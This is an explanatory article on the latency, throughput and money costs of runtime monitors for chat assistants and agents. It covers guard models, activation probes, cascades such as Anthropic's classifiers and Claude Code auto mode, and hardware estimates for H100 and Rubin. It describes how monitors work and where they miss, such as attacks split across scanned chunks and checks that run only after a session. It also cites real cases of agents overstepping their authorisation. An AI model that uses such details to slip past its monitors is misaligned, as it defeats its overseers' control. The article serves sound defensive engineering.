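# Hardware acceleration and the cost of monitoring deployed AI systems

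## What a runtime monitor does and what counts as overhead

A runtime monitor checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal state or actions while the system is in use, and can flag or stop them. A company that offers a chat assistant may want to catch requests for help making a nerve agent. A company that offers an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools such as a command line or a web browser, may want to catch a command that would wipe a customer's database. Each check takes time and computing power, and a busy service runs many of them. Hardware acceleration, which runs a computation on a circuit built for that kind of computation, is one way to reduce both.

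"Monitoring" also has a much wider official sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of an AI system after its release as monitoring, from field studies to incident tracking. Runtime monitors are the narrow part of this work that deals with single requests as they happen. Their speed matters because, unlike with a field study, someone may be waiting for the result.

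The simplest monitor is a rule, such as a list of permitted commands or a pattern that matches passwords. A guard model is a separate AI model that reads and classifies the inputs or outputs of the served model, which is the model that does the user's task. The guard model is usually the smaller of the two. An activation probe is an even smaller classifier. Its input is the served model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it produces each word, so no second model has to read the text.

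These kinds differ in speed by orders of magnitude. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for simulated robots, counting only the guard's own time in each episode. A purely rule-based guard took 0.00 seconds, to two decimal places, and fine-tuned guard models took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. The slowest system, at 22.81 seconds, was also nominally rule-based, but it called a large language model to reason about every movement before the robot made it. A monitor's overhead therefore depends on how much neural-network computation it triggers, and its label is a poor guide to that.

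### A chat request from arrival to reply

When a user sends a question to a chat assistant, the server first splits the text into tokens, short pieces of text that each have an ID number. A monitor can check the input at this stage. Microsoft, for example, runs every prompt to its Azure OpenAI Service through a set of classification models, and later does the same with the reply.

The tokens then go to an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives GPUs (graphics processors) and Google's TPUs as the common ones in data centres. The accelerator works in two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. It also computes intermediate results for each token and keeps them in the accelerator's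 memory, because every later token will need them. This store is called the KV (key-value) cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. *PrefillOnly* (2025) puts the cache at around 12 gigabytes for a request of 100,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized model, or about 120 kilobytes per token.

In the second phase, decode, the model produces the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on all the ones before it. At each step the chip reads the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Decode is therefore memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits how fast it runs, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Prefill is typically limited by arithmetic instead, and *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) points out that a single long input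 can saturate a GPU. Operators recover some of the idle time in decode by batching, which means advancing many users' replies in the same step so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Memory limits the size of a batch because each user's reply needs its own KV cache. *AlignedServe* (2026) notes that a batch of hundreds of requests usually needs more memory than the GPU has.

Monitors can run at more points during decode. A probe can read the model's internal state at each token. A guard model can read the partial output at intervals or the full output at the end. Some systems combine these methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on the served model runs throughout the exchange, and a guard model runs only when the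 probe's score crosses a threshold. This arrangement is called a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more.

### A tool call by an agent

An agent repeats the same two phases many times. The model writes a proposed action, such as a shell command. Software around the model carries it out and returns the result as new input, which the model reads before proposing the next action. If the server keeps the KV cache between rounds, only the newly added tokens need prefill.

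Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* documents the checks on one such call. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and auto mode replaces the approval prompts that a user would otherwise have to click through. When the agent tries to delete a branch (a line of development) from a shared code repository, fixed rules check the call first. They allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without further checks, but a shell command that deletes something goes to a guard model. The guard model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs a single token, block or allow. If the output is block, the guard model processes the same text again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. The second pass adds less computation than it might seem to, because nearly all of its prefill is already cached from the first.

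If the guard model allows the command, the command runs. Before the output reaches the agent, a probe scans it for text meant to hijack the agent and adds a warning if it finds any. If the guard model blocks the command, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and looks for another way to do the task.

This has been ordinary use since August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The proposed action should be listed separately among the things to monitor because it is the last point at which a check can prevent anything. A service can cut off a bad reply halfway, but it may not be able to recover a deleted branch.

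### Four costs

Overhead is the extra time, computation or money that monitoring adds, compared with running the served model alone. The overhead users notice first is latency, the time that one request waits. Ma and Patterson distinguish the time to the first token from the time to completion. A check on the input delays the first token, while a check on the finished text delays completion.

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that the system handles per second. A guard model on the same accelerator as the served model takes up memory and chip time, so the machine serves fewer people, even if none of them waits noticeably longer. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for tool calls, reports an average of 4.22 guard calls per task and about 195 generated tokens per call. An accelerator must therefore generate about 825 extra tokens per task, one after another, in the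 memory-bound phase.

Lost throughput costs money when the operator has to buy or rent more accelerators, or when customers pay for the monitor's tokens. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for the guard model's tokens. This shifted the expense to Anthropic without changing how much work the accelerators do.

The fourth cost is false alarms. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while its quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5%. Such a block usually leads to a single retry, which adds latency and uses more tokens. The slower second check removes most of these errors, but it also makes the monitor miss more dangerous actions. On a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Faster hardware doesn't change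 this tradeoff if it computes the same verdicts. It can help only if the time it saves is used to run a better monitor.

### Blocking, streaming and after-the-fact checks

How long a user waits for a monitor depends on when it must return its verdict. A blocking check must finish before the user sees the output or the action takes place. A streaming check runs repeatedly on the partial output as the model produces it. An after-the-fact check runs after the session has ended.

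Suppose a guard model needs 0.6 seconds, close to the 599.9 milliseconds per call in *StepGuard*, and the served model needs four seconds to write an answer. If the operator checks the question before starting the served model, the user has the full answer after 4.6 seconds. If both start together and the operator holds the answer until the verdict is in, the user has it after four seconds, because the verdict is ready well before the answer. Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, documents this arrangement as one of its options. Checking the complete answer also takes 4.6 seconds in total, since the check cannot begin until the answer exists. The guard model does much the same computation in each case, so running it in parallel hides its latency but doesn't save chip time or money.

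Running a check in parallel with the served model can waste compute. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for developers who build agents, warns that the model may already have consumed tokens or used tools before the check flags a problem. OpenAI therefore recommends blocking checks, which finish before the agent starts, when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when low latency matters more.

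Checks are more likely to delay agents, because the next step usually needs the result of the action under review. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured a guard model that took 1.57 seconds per step, for an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step without it. The test cases averaged between five and six steps, so a typical task ran almost nine seconds longer.

When a model's reply appears on the screen as it is written, the operator must decide how often to check it and whether to hold the text until each check finishes. By default, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock holds each chunk of the reply until the scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. It can instead send each chunk immediately and scan in the background, which adds no latency but may show the user something objectionable before the scan finishes. Bedrock cannot mask personal details in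 this second mode, because the user would already have seen them. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A reply of 2,000 characters would then need about 40 checks, and raising the interval to 500 characters would cut that to four. Another drawback of very short intervals is that guards which judge every token have only fragments of meaning to work with and raise frequent false alarms, according to *SentGuard* (2026), which proposes checking sentence by sentence.

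A guard that checks a reply as it streams adds no delay for the user if it keeps pace with the served model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of the guard's time per decision to the served model's average time per token. When the ratio is below one, the guard decides before the next token is due. For example, if the guard takes 15 milliseconds and the served model takes 25, the ratio is 0.6. Moving only the served model to a chip that is twice as fast cuts its time per token to 12.5 milliseconds and raises the ratio to 1.2. The guard then delays the reply, even though its own speed hasn't changed.

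Checks that run after a session ends don't delay it, but they also can't prevent anything that happens in it. The trade outlet IT Brief UK describes a system at OpenAI that reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion and sends suspicious cases to people. It adds that lower latency could eventually allow such reviews to happen before an agent acts. If so, faster hardware would make it possible to stop harmful actions rather than only detect them afterward.

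### Overhead relative to what

An overhead percentage means little without the running time it is measured against. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) measured rule checks on robots that run ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. In one configuration, the monitor added a median of 5.45 milliseconds per action. No person would notice that delay, but execution took 4.68 times as long because the unmonitored action took only about 1.5 milliseconds. A slowdown of that size would worry a designer of robot controllers. The guard in *StepGuard* added 2.53 seconds per task, several hundred times as much, but this was only 7.24% of the total time, which a user of a coding agent would probably accept.

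Overhead is sometimes measured against another monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports an overhead of 23.7% relative to the served model. Cunningham and colleagues report 3.5% for their newest version, but relative to the previous generation of monitors, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Both measure computation, not the extra seconds a user waits. When the baseline is a human reviewer, a monitor can save time. For example, a guard model that takes a second is faster than waiting for a person to return to the keyboard and click "approve".

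Better hardware complicates the comparison further, because it usually speeds up the served model as well. If a new accelerator doubled the speed of both the agent and the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY*, the guard would take about 0.8 seconds per step instead of 1.57. The user would wait less, but the guard's overhead would still be 42%. To lower that percentage, hardware has to help the monitor more than it helps the served model, for instance through a chip or circuit particularly suited to the monitor's work, or by running the check on a processor that the served model does not use. We therefore need to find out, for each place where a monitor can run, which of the four costs fall when the hardware improves, in seconds and in money, and whether they fall faster than the cost of running the served model alone.

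## Why monitoring costs time and computation on an accelerator

### Two operations per parameter

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters or weights. To process one token, the accelerator multiplies each weight by a number computed from the text and adds the product to a running total. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. This estimate, used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), has become a standard rule of thumb.

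The rule of two operations per parameter per token gives a quick estimate of the computation a guard model adds. Suppose the served model has 70 billion parameters, the guard has 8 billion, and both process every token once. The served model needs 140 billion operations per token and the guard 16 billion, so the guard adds about 11%, which is its parameter count divided by the served model's.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had an overhead of 23.7%, about twice as much, but they consisted of two guard models, one for inputs and one for outputs. This figure can't be used to test the rule without the models' parameter counts. A later change is consistent with the rule. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two models with a single, larger one that read the outputs along with the inputs, the amount of computation rose by about 50%.

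The rule works best on short texts. A model also compares each token with all the tokens before it. This step, attention, adds work that grows with the length of the text. The fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues is

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is how many values the model uses to represent a token at each layer. They dropped the second term because it is small when the context is much shorter than 12 times the width. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that limit is about 49,000 tokens. Few chat messages come near it, but a programming agent's session can. At 50,000 tokens, the second term adds 13 billion operations to the guard's 16 billion. It adds proportionally less to the served model, because in models of the same proportions its share shrinks with the cube root of N, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives.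 The guard's overhead then comes to about 15% instead of 11%.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the estimate further. They divide most of their parameters into sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, according to NVIDIA. For such a model, N should be the number of parameters that each token passes through. If a served model had 700 billion parameters and used 40 billion per token, an 8-billion-parameter guard would add 20% to its computation, even though the guard is only just over 1% of the model's total size.

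The guard and the served model may also process different numbers of tokens. Suppose a user sends 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and a streaming guard checks the exchange after every 100 tokens of the reply. If the guard reprocesses the whole exchange at each check, it processes 15,500 tokens and its overhead is 89%. If it keeps its own KV cache between checks, it processes each token once and the overhead is back to 11%. Cunningham and colleagues rely on such caching to run a guard model throughout a reply.

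### The roofline model

Operations measure the amount of work but not how long it takes, because an accelerator also has to fetch the weights from its memory. The usual way to estimate the time is the roofline model, which the computer scientists Williams, Waterman and Patterson devised. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives it in a few lines:

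time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip can fetch the next weights while computing with the current ones. Without any overlap, the total would be the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the larger.

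NVIDIA lists its widely used H100 accelerator at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The first figure holds only for models in which a fixed pattern of weights is zero, so How To Scale Your Model halves it to about 989 trillion for ordinary models. At that rate, the H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte.

A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so processing one token takes one operation per byte fetched. If the chip processes 100 tokens together, it fetches the weight only once and does 100 operations per byte. On an H100, fetching the weights and doing the arithmetic therefore take equal time at about 295 tokens. With fewer tokens, the arithmetic units wait for memory, and with more, their own speed is the limit.

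### Why decode leaves arithmetic units idle

In prefill, a prompt of 1,000 tokens is well past the break-even point. In decode, the chip processes only one token per step for a single user's reply. The H100 must still fetch every weight, so it does one operation per byte when it could do 295, and its arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the step.

Batching several users' replies adds little time when the batch is small. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured this on an H100 with Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. One reply alone took 11.8 milliseconds per token. Four replies together took 14.8 milliseconds to produce one token each, so the chip produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second and each user waited 25% longer per token.

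The gain shrinks as the batch grows, because the chip still has to read each reply's KV cache separately for every new token, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. The chip performs only about one operation per byte of cache it reads, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, and a larger batch doesn't change that ratio.

Suppose an H100 runs Llama-3.1-8B for 295 users, each with a context of 1,000 tokens. Fetching the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, and so does the arithmetic that uses them. But the 295 caches total 39 gigabytes and take another 11.5 milliseconds to read, so even with this many users the arithmetic units work for less than a third of the step. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, the weights and caches would no longer fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes.

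Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, since each expert receives only some of the tokens. If every token goes to 8 of 256 experts, a batch must contain about 9,400 tokens before the average expert receives 295. Hardware trends have also increased the idle time. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The step from the A100 to the H100 raised the break-even point again (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

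A guard that reads a text in prefill mostly needs arithmetic capacity, and a chip busy with decode has some to spare. An operator could in principle do some of the guard's work with the capacity that the served model leaves unused.

### Timing an 8-billion-parameter guard

On an otherwise idle H100 running at its peak rate, a guard with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes 16 milliseconds to read a text of 1,000 tokens, because the reading requires 16 trillion operations. Fetching the 16 gigabytes of weights takes only 4.8 milliseconds, and the chip can do it during the computation, so it adds no time.

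If the guard answers with a single token, such as "block", it is finished after prefill, which also produces the first output token. If it writes a 100-token rationale before its verdict, the chip has to read the 16 gigabytes of weights again for each token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds each time. The rationale adds about half a second, thirty times as long as prefill took, although it requires only a tenth as much arithmetic.

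Each check also takes a minimum amount of time. The guard needs the same 4.8 milliseconds for any text shorter than about 295 tokens, because the chip must fetch all the weights regardless of the text's length. At Amazon Bedrock's default interval, a streamed reply of 2,000 characters requires about 40 checks, which would take this guard at least 190 milliseconds in total, compared with about 8 milliseconds to read the whole reply once at the end. The operator can recover much of the difference by batching checks from many users, as with decode.

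Batching also makes each user wait longer for a rationale while reducing the chip time it takes. Suppose the H100 writes 120 rationales at once, each about a text of 1,000 tokens. Reading the caches now takes as long as reading the weights, so a step lasts 9.5 milliseconds and every user waits nearly a second. But the chip time per rationale falls from 480 milliseconds to about 8. Written rationales can therefore take little enough chip time to be practical for a busy service and still be too slow for a blocking check.

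The newest accelerator in NVIDIA's range, Rubin, shortens all of these times. NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each Rubin GPU, this time without the zero-weight assumption, and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. (An earlier specification table, which Wccftech reproduced, had 22 terabytes.)

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
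| Memory bandwidth per second | 3.35 terabytes | 19.2 terabytes |
| Break-even point | 295 tokens | 208 tokens |
| Guard reads 1,000 tokens | 16 ms | 4 ms |
| Guard writes one token | 4.8 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Guard writes 100 tokens | 480 ms | 83 ms |

For 16-bit numbers, bandwidth grew more than the arithmetic rate from the H100 to Rubin, 5.7-fold against 4-fold, which reverses the older trend. The reversal doesn't hold for 8-bit numbers. Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which raises its break-even point to about 456 tokens, compared with 295 on the H100. A guard with 8-bit weights would read the 1,000 tokens in 0.9 milliseconds and write each token in 0.4 milliseconds. The operator would have to test whether the coarser weights change the guard's verdicts.

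### How far real chips fall short

All of these times are lower bounds. How To Scale Your Model puts an H100's usual arithmetic rate at 80 to 85% of its peak, so reading 1,000 tokens would take 19 or 20 milliseconds instead of 16.

Decode can be much further from its bound. Chen ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 for one user at a time, with a context of 2,048 tokens, and got only 30% of the speed that the memory bandwidth allows. Each token took about 16 milliseconds, so a 100-token rationale would take about 1.6 seconds rather than half a second.

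Part of the gap comes from the server's main processor, which has to start hundreds of small programs on the GPU for every token. A fast GPU finishes each one so quickly that it has to wait for the next. NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs avoids this by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it. On the H100, it cut Qwen-2.5-7B's time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. On the L4, a cheaper card with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, the gain was only 3%, because fetching the weights took most of the time.

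Chen used plain PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library. The main production serving systems already use CUDA Graphs, so a commercial guard should come closer to the bound. Still, the 3 milliseconds that the replay saved is more than three times Rubin's 0.83 milliseconds per token. If the software around a guard wastes that much time on every token, most of the benefit of the new memory is lost.

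### Which hardware property helps which monitor

A higher arithmetic rate speeds up guards that read a lot and write almost nothing, such as a classifier that checks prompts, documents or tool results and answers with one token. If memory bandwidth stays the same, the served model decodes no faster, so the guard accounts for less of the total waiting time. Going from the H100 to Rubin at 16-bit precision has the opposite effect, because the guard's reading time falls less than the served model's time per token. The served model could generate about 40% more tokens during one check on Rubin than on the H100.

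More memory bandwidth speeds up guards that reason in writing before they decide, and guards that make many short checks. Storing the weights in fewer bits has a similar effect because the chip has less to fetch, but only if the software supports it well. With 16-bit weights, Qwen-2.5-7B took 62 milliseconds per token on Chen's L4. One common way of running it with 4-bit weights cut this only to 59 milliseconds, while another, with code written for that generation of GPU, cut it to 17, not far behind the H100's 11.8 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. At the rental prices Chen quotes, $0.30 an hour for the L4 and $3.50 for the H100, a guard that handles one request at a time would be several times cheaper to run on the L4. Large batches could change this result.

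On-chip memory is much faster than the separate memory next to the chip, but it holds far less, so it helps most when all of a monitor's weights fit in it. Ma and Patterson note that Cerebras and Groq designed chips to use only on-chip memory, and that both companies had to add external memory as language models outgrew it. Guard models are smaller, so chips that use only on-chip memory may suit them better.

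Links between chips matter when a model is too big for one chip. The 8-billion-parameter guard easily fits on a single H100, but a guard with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two. Splitting it over eight chips instead of two would cut the time to fetch the weights from 21 milliseconds to about 5, because each chip fetches only its own part, but the chips must exchange partial results many times per token. These messages are small during decode, so Ma and Patterson argue that the delay of each message matters more than the link's bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* likewise finds that memory bandwidth and network delay limit decode speed.

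If the guard and the served model run on different chips, the link between them carries little more than text. A thousand token IDs amount to a few kilobytes, so a faster link saves almost no time. A monitor that reads activations needs far more data. In LLaMA 2-13B, activations take up about 10 kilobytes per token at each of the 40 layers, or roughly 400 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, so it makes more sense to run such a monitor on the chip that already holds them.

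## Running separate guard models on existing accelerators

Serving software can make a guard model much cheaper to run on existing hardware by reducing the guard's work or hiding its delay. This matters most for agents, which NVIDIA (2026) estimates would need tens or even hundreds of verdicts per session if every message, model call and tool call were checked. Some techniques shorten each check and others reduce the total chip time for all checks, and the two aims can conflict.

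### Batching

Batching doesn't change the number of operations per check. According to the roofline model, it saves chip time only while fetching the guard's weights takes longer than the arithmetic. On an H100, this is true for batches of up to about 295 tokens.

NVIDIA has published measurements below and above such a limit, although not for safety guards. It timed a small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search, on inputs of only 20 tokens. When the chip handled one request at a time, each took 7.8 milliseconds and throughput was 126 inputs per second. With five requests in progress at once, each took 8.8 milliseconds and throughput rose to 547 inputs per second. With fifteen, each took 20.6 milliseconds and throughput rose to only 662.

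Batching helped much less with long inputs. NVIDIA also tested a reranker, a model with about a billion parameters that scores passages by relevance, on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card. Each request contained 20 passages of 514 tokens, or more than 10,000 tokens in total. One request took 85 milliseconds. With five at once, each took 371 milliseconds, and throughput rose only from 230 to 264 passages per second, because a single request already kept the chip busy and the others mostly waited. Batching should therefore help a lot with guards that check short chat messages or single commands, but little with those that check long documents.

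Batching can save money but make each decision slower. In *Decisions Are All You Need*, Reini tested decider-2b, a 1.9-billion-parameter model that picks an answer from a fixed list, on Snowflake's cloud service. One client got 231 decisions in 37.4 seconds, at $0.051 per thousand decisions. Eight clients together got the same 231 decisions in 17.7 seconds, at $0.024 per thousand. If the clients sent their requests without pause, the average time per decision rose from 0.16 seconds to about 0.6. That would be fine for a check after the session has ended, but probably not for one that blocks every step of an agent.

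### Reusing the KV cache

A guard often receives text that it has already processed. Its instructions are the same for every request, and in a long session each check includes most of the text from the previous check. If the server keeps the guard's KV cache for this text, the guard processes only the new text. This reduces both latency and computation, but by different amounts.

Uber relies on this for the agents that serve its customers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose instructions list what an agent may and may not do, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice, for example. About 93% of each input is identical from one request to the next, and the guard answers with a single token. If the 8-billion-parameter guard from the previous section had a 1,000-token input with the same proportion of repeated text, it would process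 only 70 tokens and do 93% less arithmetic. But its time on an H100 would fall only from 16 milliseconds to 4.8, because the chip would still have to fetch all the weights.

The repeated text has to come first, because the cached values for each token depend on everything before it. A developer who puts the current time or the user's name at the top of the instructions loses the benefit of caching.

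For agents, a cache saves more computation as the session gets longer. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and the guard checks the whole transcript after each call. Over the session, the guard processes 1,275,000 tokens without a cache and 50,000 with one. But the cache takes up memory. For a guard like Llama-3.1-8B, it needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or about 6.6 gigabytes by the end of the session. If a tool then runs for ten minutes, the operator has to either keep that memory occupied or delete the cache and use about a second of chip time to rebuild it.

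### Weights with fewer bits

Storing the guard's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to fetch. The number of operations stays the same, but an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the guard can process 1,000 tokens in 8 milliseconds instead of 16.

With many 4-bit weight formats, the chip fetches the small weights but converts them back to 16 bits before doing the arithmetic. Fetching less data speeds up a guard that writes out its reasoning but does almost nothing for one that reads a long text and answers with one token.

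The guard's smaller weights also leave more memory for the served model when both run on the same chip. An 8-billion-parameter guard occupies 16 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 4 gigabytes with 4-bit weights. If the served model is Llama-3.1-8B, the 12 gigabytes saved can hold the KV caches of about 90 more users, each with a context of 1,000 tokens.

Compressing a guard model by storing its weights at lower precision can shift its scores slightly, which may change the verdict on cases close to the blocking threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tests this on an 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model. An operator who compresses a guard may need to set a new threshold.

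### Small guards that decide in one pass

Many guards are language models retrained to write a verdict, often with a list of the rules the text breaks. An 8-billion-parameter guard on an H100 takes 16 milliseconds to read 1,000 tokens and about 90 more to write a 20-token verdict.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters. The guard is an encoder, a model that processes the whole text once and produces scores instead of words. Its input contains the text and the names of all the categories, with a marker in front of each name. The encoder processes all of this together, and a very small network then converts the values at each marker into a score. One pass covers the safety of the prompt and the reply, whether the reply is a refusal, 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

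GLiGuard had an average F1 score of 87.7 on five sets of test prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger guards. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score with a maximum of 100. Zaratiana and colleagues report up to 17 times lower latency and up to 16 times higher throughput. According to Pioneer's *GLiGuard*, the speed tests ran on a single A100 and compared the model with three guards of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The largest is 90 times the size of GLiGuard, so the speedup is much smaller than the difference in size. Fixed overhead, such as starting programs on the GPU, probably accounts for part of the gap.

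An encoder can't reuse a KV cache when a text grows. In an ordinary language model, each token's values depend only on the tokens before it, so they remain valid when new text arrives. In an encoder they also depend on later tokens, so the guard has to reprocess the whole text at every check. This may not matter for a guard this small. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token exchange checked after every 100 tokens of the reply, a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder needs about 9 trillion operations in total, while the 8-billion-parameter guard needs 32 trillion even with a cache.

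Small guards typically don't reason before giving a verdict, and it's not clear how much accuracy they lose as a result. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guards with and without written reasoning, built on the same base models of 1.24 and 3 billion parameters. Reasoning didn't measurably improve accuracy. It changed the guard's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs, at roughly 100 times the inference cost. An encoder with 395 million parameters did as well as the 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning guard.

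Anthropic's experience with auto mode suggests the opposite, since the reasoning pass there removed most of the false blocks. The two results may be compatible. A message's wording often makes it obvious whether it asks for something harmful, but an agent's authorisation to delete a branch depends on what the user said earlier. Larger models may also gain more from reasoning than models with one or three billion parameters.

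Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which detects attempts to hijack or jailbreak a model, is smaller still, with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) tested both on recorded runs of ten agent models. The larger version reduced successful attacks by 57%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. The smaller version reduced successful attacks by 41% without affecting task completion, but it was weaker in languages other than English.

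Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends splitting texts that exceed the model's 512-token limit and scanning the pieces in parallel. A web page of 10,000 tokens makes 20 pieces. The arithmetic for one piece would take the larger version of the model about 0.1 milliseconds at an H100's peak rate, so even 20 pieces need very little compute. However, an attack might go unnoticed if it is split between pieces.

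*GuardNet* (2026) presents a guard that runs on an ordinary processor, without an accelerator. It combines several small recurrent networks, an older type of network that processes text word by word. Its F1 score is lower than those of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it is about 400 times faster than such models on the same processor.

Decision models are a newer option. Like encoder guards, they give a choice or a probability without writing any text, but they accept questions on any subject. TypeSafe, an AI company, released one called Jev in September 2026. According to PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?*, a developer can send it several questions about the same data in one request, such as whether a tool call is safe, and it answers them all in one pass. Companies already consider these models as substitutes for guards. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril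 et al., 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and latency.

General-purpose language models instructed to act as judges are among the slowest guards, and *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports times for them. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) gives absolute times for a family of models similar to the encoders, and for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that generates its verdict as text.

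| Guard | Hardware and load | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, fastest version | A100, one request at a time | 19 ms |
| WildGuard | A100, one request at a time | 744 ms |
| Uber's Persona Guardrail | 5 to 50 requests per second | 19–25 ms (median) |
| GuardNet | ordinary processor | about 50 ms |
| decider-2b | Snowflake's cloud service | 103 ms (median) |
| Jev | TypeSafe's own service | 70–500 ms |
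| General-purpose models as judges | their developers' services | 1,500–5,900 ms |

The texts and tasks differ, so the table is not a ranking, but it suggests that the choice of guard can matter more than a new accelerator. Switching from WildGuard to the encoder cut the time 39-fold on the same chip, while switching from an H100 to a Rubin cuts the time per written token by at most about sixfold. *GLiNER Guard* reports that encoders are still weaker than larger guards at judging replies and texts in several languages.

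Many published latencies come from tests that send one request at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, used this method on B200-class GPUs. Such tests compare models fairly, but they don't measure how long a check takes on a busy server. Uber's figures are more informative about that, with one check in ten taking longer than 57 to 61 milliseconds, more than twice the median.

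### Running checks at the same time

When several guards run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest. The total computation stays the same, so the operator needs enough free capacity to run them all at once.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* added guards one by one to a chatbot running on Llama 3.1 70B. Without guards, a response took 0.91 seconds on average. Adding an 8-billion-parameter content-safety guard, which checked both the question and the reply, raised this to 1.29 seconds. Adding a small jailbreak detector raised it to 1.36 seconds, and adding another 8-billion-parameter guard, which checked whether the question was on topic, raised it to 1.44 seconds. The share of policy violations the system caught rose from 75% to 98.9%.

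The topic guard is as large as the content-safety guard but added only 0.08 seconds, possibly because it ran alongside the other checks on the question. NVIDIA doesn't give the schedule, the GPU or the load, so the figures are hard to apply elsewhere. The percentage slowdown also depends on the length of the replies. NVIDIA reports about 113 tokens per second without guards, so an average reply had only about 100 tokens. The three guards together added about half a second, which made such a reply take 58% longer. The same delay would add about 6% to a 1,000-token reply that took nine seconds.

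A guard model can also check the user's input while the served model is processing it. Suppose a served model with 70 billion parameters runs on four H100s and takes 35 milliseconds to read a 1,000-token question. An 8-billion-parameter guard on a fifth H100 finishes in 16 milliseconds, before the served model produces its first token, so the check adds no delay. If the guard shares the four H100s instead, it adds 4 milliseconds whether the two models run together or in turn, because both are in prefill, which uses all of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

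Uber decided against this kind of overlap. Pal and colleagues want each request approved before the agent starts and each response approved before the customer sees it. A less strict arrangement would let the agent start reasoning but hold its first tool call until the request is approved. The operator would waste some computation if the request were rejected, but the agent would not have taken any unapproved action.

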